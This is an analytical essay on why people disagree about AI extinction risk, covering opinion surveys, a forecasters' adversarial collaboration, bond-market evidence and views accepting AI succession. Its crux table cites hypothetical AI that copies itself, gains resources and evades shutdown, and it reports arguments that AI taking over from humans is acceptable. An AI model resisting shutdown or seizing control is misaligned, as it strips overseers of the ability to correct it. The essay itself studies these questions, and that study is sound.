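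People who think a catastrophe is very likely may still not demand action. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people's beliefs about how the world will end predicted whether they wanted to prevent global dangers, including AI, or ignore them. Someone who thinks God or fate has already decided how the world will end could put the chance of doom at 90% and see no point in a safety programme.

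People's concern about a danger also doesn't show how they rank it against other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. AI may have risen in the ranking since then, but many people can worry about a problem and still rank it low. A legislator who responds to voters' main concerns could therefore neglect AI even if most of her voters thought it might kill them.

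### Attempts to change minds about AI

The Harvard event shows how an hour of argument can affect a sympathetic audience. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the study, spoke for about 13 minutes. A Harvard physicist then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections and drawing out his case, before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

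Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

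Priority ratings and probability estimates rose together, as one would expect if estimates of the risk influence priorities. But the study had no control group, and the talk may have changed how people felt about the stakes as well as their estimates of the odds. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. The priority question was also easy to agree with. It asked whether reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 93% had agreed at least somewhat before the talk. Coleman and colleagues made people choose between extinction and problems such as healthcare, which may be why their participants' priorities hardly changed.

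In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages about AI, drawn at random from 18. From each set, people picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. The 18 messages included three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

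The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit they haven't tested whether these tendencies explain reactions to AI. Their result also fits several simpler explanations. A person might choose a message about jobs because she thinks unemployment more likely than extinction, cares more about it, or thinks a petition could help with it. In the five-country survey, 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs. In various polls, around 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI, so a lack of concern seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

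The method compares messages with each other, so the least motivating message might still have motivated many people. It also relies on people's own reports of what would make them act. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single message can distort the result for its theme. For example, the average for mental health fell sharply because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

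### Problems with stated answers

People are especially unreliable when they state small probabilities. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by a researcher named Greenberg that used the same wording and had more than 200 respondents each. The median estimate was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, 100,000 times lower. A survey with that much error can't show whether the public's own estimate justifies a given programme.

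Americans' estimates of extinction risk contradict each other across surveys. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause over a century at only 5%, even though that includes extinction from AI. The samples differed, but asking about one vivid danger may also lead people to give it a higher probability than they would give all dangers together.

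Another problem is that people's stated concern grows much more slowly than the number of lives at stake, which is called insensitivity to scale. The city experiment gives some idea of how large this effect is. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as a city of one million. Suppose someone values lives equally and would give top priority to saving the city only if its destruction were certain. She should then give top priority to a threat to everyone at a chance of 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. But half of the participants who had just considered the city set their threshold for the whole world at 9.5% or more, which is at least 760 times as high.

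Many people probably chose a percentage that sounded serious without doing any arithmetic. Taken literally, that threshold would imply that they place almost no value on the additional eight billion lives. Stated thresholds are therefore a poor measure of values, though they are among the few available.

Small changes in a questionnaire can affect answers more than the experimental treatment does. In the control groups, the average priority for preventing extinction was 0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the training experiment, on the same scale and within two months. This gap of 1.2 points is about twelve times the effect of the city question. One possible reason is that the city questionnaire had just asked everyone to imagine a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it occurred.

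People also contradict themselves within a single survey. In the 2022 American sample, 63% said that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority, but 71% said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate to deserve top priority. At least 34% must have said both. It is easy to agree with a statement that sounds important, so researchers can learn little from that agreement about what a person would give up.

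If everyone paid the same share, spending 11% of the world's income on preventing extinction would take $8,800 a year from a household that earns $80,000. The participants who named such figures didn't have to pay them, so economists would call their answers cheap talk.

### Varying likelihood and severity separately

A better experiment would randomly tell participants how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill. Some might read about a 0.1% risk to a million people, others about a 10% risk to everyone, and others about the remaining combinations. Each would then say how much tax she would pay to halve the risk. Fixing the share of the risk removed would keep doubts about tractability from affecting the comparison. The researcher could describe the typical answer as

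S = k × p^b × N^c,

where S is the spending, p the stated probability, N the number of deaths and k a constant. If b is 1, people pay ten times as much to halve a danger that is ten times as likely. If b is 0.1, they pay only 26% more. The exponent c measures their response to the number of deaths in the same way.

These exponents matter because a large difference in beliefs may have little effect on spending. Suppose a worried group thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as everyone else does, and the loss twice as great. If both exponents are 1, it will spend 20 times as much, mostly because of the probability gap. If b, the exponent on probability, is only 0.1 and the other is still 1, it will spend about 2.5 times as much, mostly because of the value gap. So even a survey that measured both gaps perfectly would not show which one affected spending more.

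Existing experiments have used parts of this design. Schubert and colleagues randomly varied what a catastrophe would destroy and asked people how bad it would be, but not what they would pay to prevent it. The city question made the scale of the loss more vivid, and the training in expected value unintentionally changed people's estimates. ORI plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on extinction, including tests of different messages about the risk, as part of *The End of the World*, a research project that began in May 2025.

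Random assignment can't make participants believe the probabilities they are given. Someone who thinks AI is harmless may read that it has a 10% chance of killing everyone and answer as if the chance were close to zero. She would then seem indifferent to probability when she had only rejected the researcher's estimate.

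## What debates between worried and sceptical forecasters show

Forecasters who have argued about the danger of AI for weeks can say much more about why they disagree than survey respondents, who may answer in seconds without ever having thought about the subject. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find out why they disagreed.

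Its first attempt was a tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various disasters and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's estimates much. Critics suspected that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the subject, or that none of them had made a good case for worrying.

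### Two months of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a smaller, more intensive study that the institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The researchers recruited eleven sceptics from people who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. They also recruited eleven worried participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

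The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds.

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or an extreme collapse. A collapse counted only if it kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

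| Group | Median chance by 2100, before | Median, after | Range, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

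Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well in a final survey. However, a reader of the institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the worried group's best arguments left out the one that the worried group had put first, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics stressed instead that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

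These two starting points can produce very different estimates. If extinction requires five independent steps and each has a 25% chance, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent successes and each has a 95% chance, the chance of extinction is about 23%. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' original medians, and they don't depend on how much anyone cares about extinction.

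### Events that would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how much the gap between a worried participant and a sceptic should narrow or widen, on average, once both knew whether the event had happened. The table gives the result for the median pair.

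| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried median | Chance, sceptical median | Expected change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% narrower |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% narrower |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system that has sought power | 30% | 5% | 2.0% narrower |
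| The computing needed for top performance in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% narrower |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% narrower |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 1.5% wider |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 10.3% wider |

The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. A worried participant with the pseudonym Yael put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%, while a sceptic called Blake put it at 0.2%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, which would widen their disagreement. If they didn't, Yael's estimate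 would fall to 19.4%. Both thought this result more likely, so on average the answer would narrow their gap by about one percentage point.

Each group trusted people like its own members. The most informative event for the sceptics was a rise in the median superforecaster's estimate to 5% by 2030. For the worried group, it was well-known safety researchers becoming less worried, which wouldn't change the median sceptic's forecast at all.

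Forecasts of what AI would be able to do in the near term explained little of the groups' disagreement about risk. When asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance and the median worried participant gave 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups differed more about the longer term: how soon AI would far surpass people, whether its goals would endanger them, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

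The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the summary suggested that this was unavoidable, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against its arguments. The second reader added that the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, while people in AI safety would have to give up the belief that their work was among the most important in history. But superforecasters earned their records on questions about much shorter periods; in one large forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Their judgement of an argument about the next 75 years therefore deserves less deference.

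### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median estimate of the chance of at least one of them was 30% among sceptics and 40% among worried participants.

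The researchers changed both the period and the list of harms, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more. On another question, the median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. Counting disasters that leave survivors therefore reduces the gap from 250-fold to 32-fold, which is still large. The longer period probably accounts for much of the remaining reduction, although this question left out low well-being.

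Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

Whether a disagreement about dates should affect spending depends partly on values. At a discount rate of 3% a year from 2023, a loss in 2045 counts for about half its full value, and the same loss in 2450 counts for about one 300,000th. Someone who cares only about people alive today would ignore the later loss. A sceptic who doesn't discount future lives should care about both losses equally, and would need another reason to spend little now, such as believing that today's research can't help with a danger four centuries away.

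### What the collaboration says about values

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement with the arguments, different short-term forecasts, different long-term forecasts, and wider differences in worldview, such as how much to trust theory. They didn't test whether the groups cared differently about extinction.

Some sceptics made unprompted remarks that suggest they cared a great deal. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If he meant it, the two groups might want similar budgets even if their probability estimates were far apart. The remarks come from a few people who had volunteered to spend weeks on the subject, so they are weak evidence about sceptics in general.

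The recruitment also limits what the study can show about values. The researchers chose people because their probabilities differed, so they were certain to find a probability gap. They would not have put two people on opposite sides if both put the risk at 5% but disagreed about whether it mattered. To look for a value gap, researchers could recruit people who agree on the probability but disagree about how much to spend on reducing the risk, then have them debate for two months.

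### The record on short-term forecasts

Some of the tournament's AI forecasts have already proved far too slow. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred. The experts had also badly underestimated progress.

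This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for new AI abilities, but a weaker reason to distrust their extinction estimates. Suppose a sceptic reached an estimate of 0.1% by giving powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.11% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived. Learning that it was certain to arrive would raise her estimate only to 0.11%. To go much higher, she would have to change her mind about what such an AI would do.

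Faster AI progress matters more to sceptics who thought the risk was low this century because they expected a long delay. One of them, called James in the study, said his view of the risk would be very different for the 22nd or 23rd century, because advanced AI would take time to appear, to go wrong and to kill everyone. If it appears decades earlier than he expected, more of that danger falls before 2100. Quick progress doesn't prove the worried group right about AI's goals, though, because a system can win a mathematics medal without having the goal of harming people.

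The long-run forecasts will be almost impossible to score. If humanity survives until 2100, both sides can say they considered this the most likely outcome. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.12% gave survival a 99.88% chance, and one who put it at 20% gave survival an 80% chance, so survival would favour the sceptic by a ratio of only about 1.25 to 1.

### Sorting the arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for value disagreements in existing conversations from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives. The latest version of their study covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

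Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises supporting them. A third model compared the two results and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation (a judgement that something is good or bad). They also added unstated premises that a guest's argument depended on.

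The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82% were contradictory. For each of these, the models listed the points of disagreement and identified the root ones, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
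|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Relative to how often each subject came up, guests disagreed about values less often than expected and about forecasts more than twice as often as expected. For example, Yann LeCun argued that AI would improve gradually enough for people to fix problems as they arose, and that many good AI systems could restrain a bad one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people could not permanently control systems able to modify themselves, and that humanity would get no second chance. Koçak and colleagues read both men as considering extinction unacceptable.

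The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement on moral values about either extinction or jobs. In the newer figures, however, about one in nine root disagreements about extinction was evaluative. The method can detect value disagreements where they are common. In arguments about AI companions, a third of all disagreements were evaluative, because guests differed over whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person.

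Two doctoral students checked 200 of the guests' extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. Their check didn't cover the later step, in which the models compared guests to identify their disagreements.

Unstated values are a particular problem because the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises, assuming that each guest was arguing coherently. If a guest says that AI won't take over, a model may reasonably infer that he thinks a takeover would be bad, when he wouldn't mind one. This error would make a disagreement about values look like agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that months of face-to-face debate would have revealed hidden values, and they cite the journal version of the adversarial collaboration, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), as also finding no moral conflict. But the 2024 report on that debate did not include a test for moral conflict.

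The count also gives every root disagreement the same weight. Two guests might disagree about eight causal claims that hardly affect what they would spend, and about one value that affects it a lot, such as whether people not yet born matter. The count would attribute only a ninth of their disagreement to values. Most of these guests were also debating whether AI is dangerous, which naturally leads to arguments about causes and forecasts. People debating how much tax money to spend on safety might disagree about values much more often.

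### What AI experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found that experts who worry about AI have different factual beliefs from those who don't. Severin Field, who ran the survey, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of them were academics.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that anyone could simply switch off a badly behaved system. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement that we can always switch AI off averaged 2.9 among academics and 1.3 among the handful of safety researchers.

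None of the nine statements Field asked people to rate was about how bad a catastrophe would be, and some mixed beliefs with values. For example, the 42% who agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" may have expected it to arrive very late, or may have cared little about what happens after their own lifetimes.

What people want may also affect what they believe. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the off switch 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted anyone to build AGI rated it 1.8. Confidence in an off switch is a good reason to want AGI sooner. But someone who badly wants AGI's benefits, such as a cure for a sick relative, also has a motive to believe the switch will work. If that motive shaped her belief, her values would have lowered her estimate of the risk, but a survey would record only a difference in beliefs.

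### People who would accept AI in charge

Some people explicitly hold different values. Matthew Barnett, who argues for developing AI faster, says he is largely comfortable with humans losing power to AI. He regards the wish to keep humans in charge as an arbitrary preference for our own species. Another writer told him that his estimates of existential risk were close to the median, apparently among effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. Barnett answered that his different values and assumptions should count at least as much as his final number. He would accept a noticeable increase in risk to get AI's benefits sooner, but doubts he would accept an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk to cure ageing.

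Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of fearing it. Someone who agrees with him could put the chance of AI replacing humanity at 90% and see no reason to spend anything on preventing it.

Barnett's opposition to heavy regulation rests partly on factual claims, not only on his values. He expects AIs to be conscious and, because they learn from human writing, to share many human concepts. If he became convinced that they felt nothing, he would lose much of his reason for treating their interests as comparable to ours. He also expects AIs to pursue their goals by working and trading within the law, and he thinks making them behave well will be fairly easy.

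Some of Barnett's critics don't put humans first either. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were the most willing to agree that some current or future AIs may have welfare we should care about. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that an AI could deserve moral concern and still want things that would make the future worse. Others reply that handing the future to AI can't be undone, so it is worth waiting years for even a slightly better chance of a good outcome.

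### How a definition can hide a difference in values

Researchers who ask only for the probability of an existential catastrophe can't easily detect people like Barnett and Sutton. Two people, Ana and Ben, could agree exactly about what AI might do by 2100 but want different things from it. Ana wants humans to stay in charge. Ben cares only whether the future contains conscious beings, human or machine, who are doing well.

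| Outcome by 2100 | Chance, according to both | A catastrophe to Ana? | A catastrophe to Ben? | A catastrophe under the 2023 study's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out, leaving nothing conscious | 2% | yes | yes | yes |
| Humans die out and flourishing, conscious AIs replace them | 3% | yes | no | yes |
| Humans live comfortably under permanent AI rule | 15% | yes | no | no |
| Humans stay in charge | 80% | no | no | no |
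| Stated chance of existential catastrophe | | 20% | 2% | 5% |

Ben accepts every forecast that Ana does, but he doesn't think most of the outcomes she counts as catastrophes are bad. If an interviewer asks for their chance of an existential catastrophe without defining it, Ana says 20% and Ben says 2%. Showing Ben more evidence of danger wouldn't close this gap, because he already agrees with Ana about what is likely to happen. A programme that lowered the chance of permanent AI rule from 15% to 5%, and kept humans in charge instead, would be worth a great deal to Ana and nothing to Ben.

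The definition in the 2023 study prevents that mistake, but an observer might wrongly conclude that Ana and Ben agree about AI risk because both would say 5%. They would still vote against each other on almost any policy meant to keep humans in charge.

One of the worried participants who lowered their estimates during the study did so by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't qualify as one under the study's definition. So the worried group's median could fall even if its members were just as afraid of losing control. The institute accepts that its definition of an AI takeover may not match what people consider a good or bad future. It could avoid much of this problem by describing each outcome plainly and asking how likely it is before asking how bad it would be.

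## What market prices and private choices show

Ana and Ben disagree about whether permanent AI rule would be a catastrophe, but both would lose their pensions if humanity died out in 2040. Most people want a comfortable old age, whatever they want from the far future, and someone who expects to be dead in twenty years has less reason to save for it.

Saving and lending decisions can help test why a society neglects AGI risk. If the only reason is that its members don't care about future generations, they should still take the risk seriously when they handle their own money. They would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. If people instead save as usual and lend for thirty years at ordinary rates, they probably don't expect a catastrophe. This test doesn't depend on how much people care about future generations, but other values, such as impatience, still affect the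 result.

### How a risk of extinction raises interest rates

Suppose a person can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at the real (after-inflation) interest rate r. She has three reasons to value next year's money less. She may be impatient and discount next year's pleasure by a fraction ρ. Humanity may die out during the year, with probability δ. And if her consumption grows by a fraction g, an extra dollar next year will add less to her welfare by a fraction of about γ × g, where γ measures how much she dislikes uneven consumption.

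She will keep lending until the last dollar is worth the same to her either way:

1 = (1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^(−γ).

When the yearly figures are small, this is close to

r = ρ + δ + γg.

A 20% risk of extinction spread evenly over 20 years is about 1.1% a year, because a 98.9% chance of surviving each year gives an 80% chance of surviving all twenty. This adds about 1.1 percentage points to the real interest rate. If impatience is 1%, growth is 1.5% and γ is 1, the rate rises from 2.5% to 3.6%.

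The same reasoning shows how much other beliefs should add to the yearly rate on a 20-year loan, again with γ at 1.

| What lenders believe about the next 20 years | Added to the real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of extinction | 0.05 |
| 5% chance of extinction | 0.3 |
| 20% chance of extinction | 1.1 |
| 50% chance of extinction | 3.5 |
| 20% chance that AI makes everyone ten times richer | 1.0 |
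| Certainty that AI makes everyone ten times richer | about 12 |

A 20% chance of enormous wealth raises interest rates almost as much as a 20% chance of extinction, because repayment would be nearly useless to lenders who were already very rich and completely useless to lenders who were dead. A high interest rate therefore can't show which of the two outcomes lenders expect.

### The argument from low rates

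In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who think AI will soon transform the world expect either rapid growth or extinction, and either expectation should raise real interest rates. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly overestimating how long it would take.

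Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses growth of more than 30% a year as its benchmark for the good outcome. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-protected bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, the real interest rate rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. The main analysis also left out surveys in which expected growth had moved by more than half a point, although including them mostly gave similar results. Predicting the effect of 30% growth from such small changes relies heavily on the theory.

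The June 2026 version of the paper makes the same argument. According to Andrews and Farboodi, whose study is discussed next, it finds that medium-term real rates are higher in countries where forecasters expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Earlier studies, which mostly used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, had found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates.

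In March 2026, Halperin still thought markets were not expecting an imminent transformation. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He treats the rate as a rough check that can rule out growth of 30% a year in the near future, but he doesn't think it could reliably detect growth of 5%, which would still be astonishing for the United States.

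The check is even rougher for extinction. A 20% chance that humanity dies out within 30 years would add only about 0.75 points to the 30-year rate. If growth is 1.5% and γ is 1, a rate of 2.75% is consistent with either impatience of 1.25% and no risk, or impatience of 0.5% and a 20% risk. Nobody can measure lenders' impatience precisely enough to tell which is right.

Smaller risks are hard to detect in interest rates. A 1% chance of extinction over 20 years adds 0.05 percentage points to the rate, while real long-term rates have risen by more than three points since the depths of the pandemic, for reasons that Halperin thinks probably have more to do with monetary policy. Yet by Jones's arithmetic, removing that 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to each person. A government could therefore have a strong case for spending on AI safety even if bond markets had priced the risk perfectly and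 nobody could see it in the rates.

Markets may also be slow to correct a mistake about extinction risk. An investor who expects faster growth than others do can bet on rising interest rates and spend her winnings if she is right. But a bet on extinction benefits her only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If she thinks they will stay calm until the end, she has little reason to trade on her belief, so prices may never reflect it.

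### Bond yields around new AI models

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) examined how yields on US government bonds changed when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Looking at changes in yields avoids having to decide what level of interest rates is normal.

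Bond yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before an AI model's release, possibly because outside experts had already tried some of the models. Yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release, and the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds.

To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around those dates. They also separated the releases according to forecasts on the website Metaculus. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which suggests that the news was better than forecasters had expected, and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of yield changes at least this large if the releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

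| Releases | Within 15 trading days | Within 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 after which forecasters expected AI sooner | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 after which forecasters expected AI later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The falls were concentrated around the releases that suggested faster progress, as one would expect if investors were reacting to AI. But the evidence is thin. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. Other news also moved yields, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before GPT-4's release. Leaving out any one date hardly changes the result, but leaving out certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. A second test, which doesn't assume that companies choose their release dates at random, gives weaker results: 8% and 15% for all releases, and 3% and 12% for those that suggested faster progress.

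The share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, showed no clear pattern around the releases. If investors learned enough about AI from these releases to move the price of 20-year government bonds, one might expect Nvidia's share price to move too. The lack of a pattern isn't decisive, because good news about AI could increase Nvidia's expected profits but also bring it more competitors.

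In his follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren also found that yields fell when companies released models that they kept under their own control, but they rose after the release of models that anyone could download. Both kinds of release show what AI can do, so investors may have been reacting partly to who would profit from it.

### What the falling yields mean

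Yields fell after impressive AI releases, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the interest-rate argument. According to that version, yields should have risen if investors thought that faster AI progress meant either more growth or more danger.

Andrews and Farboodi calculated what the fall would mean if a single typical investor priced bonds by a rule like the one above. With γ at 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or about 3 points in total. An extreme outcome here means extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings.

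Neither explanation is very believable. It would be odd if investors saw a series of ever more capable models and concluded that AI would do less for growth, and almost as odd if faster progress made them feel safer from AI. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the numbers surprisingly large and consider several other reasons for yields to fall.

Andrews and Farboodi's interpretation has also changed as their study has grown. An earlier version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The economics blog Marginal Revolution presented that version in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of assets that have no direct connection with it. Yields fell in both versions, which can suggest either that investors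 doubt AI's promise or that they believe in it, depending on one's theory of interest rates.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, asked whether hopes for AI could explain the rise in interest rates since 2020. They studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. By many estimates, it has risen by about one percentage point. The changes in their four estimates of the natural rate during the three days around each AI release added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so AI news doesn't seem to have caused the rise. They took their release dates from earlier studies, including Andrews and Farboodi's, so this is a useful check with different measures but not independent confirmation. They also warn that the period is short and that estimates of the natural rate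 are imprecise.

### Why someone who expects AGI might save more

The rule predicts that people will save less if they expect to be richer, but someone who isn't sure that she will share in the wealth may save more. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will triple her income and a 50% chance that it will halve it. She expects her income to rise by 75% on average. If γ is 1, a dollar will be worth a third as much to her as it is today if her income triples, and twice as much if it halves. On average it will be worth about 1.17 times as much as today, so she should save more. If everyone were in her position, the 20-year interest rate would be about 0.8 points lower than if incomes stayed the same. If everyone were instead certain of a 75% rise, it would be about 2.8 points higher.

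Economists call this precautionary saving. Chow and colleagues accept that it could lower rates if AI makes people's future incomes uncertain enough. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, changes in uncertainty explain almost none of the fall in yields. But that model assumes everyone can insure against every risk, which rules out most of the worker's problem.

In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI could raise growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In such an economy, the gains go largely to people who own shares and other risky assets. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to consume less even as the economy booms, so they are willing to lend at very low rates. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe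 bonds rises from 6% to over 20%.

An earlier model of Maresca's gave the opposite result. In that model, people raced to build up wealth before AI arrived because wealth would determine who controlled the AI, and interest rates rose to as much as 16%. According to Blockworks, Maresca thinks his two papers mark the two ends of what is theoretically possible. If he is right, almost any interest rate between zero and 16% is compatible with a widespread belief in AGI.

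Several other mechanisms could also break the link between growth and interest rates:

- Rich households save a larger share of their income than poor ones. If AI's profits go mostly to the rich, the supply of savings may grow and push rates down.
- Faster growth would bring in more taxes and make US government debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi doubt that this explains their results, because the cost of insuring against a US default didn't follow the same pattern.
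- People may care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. If everyone gets rich together, an extra dollar is worth as much as before, so expecting growth gives nobody a reason to save less.
- AI may invent things worth buying. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't a single thing, and money could stay valuable to a rich person if it could buy a cure for ageing that doesn't exist today.

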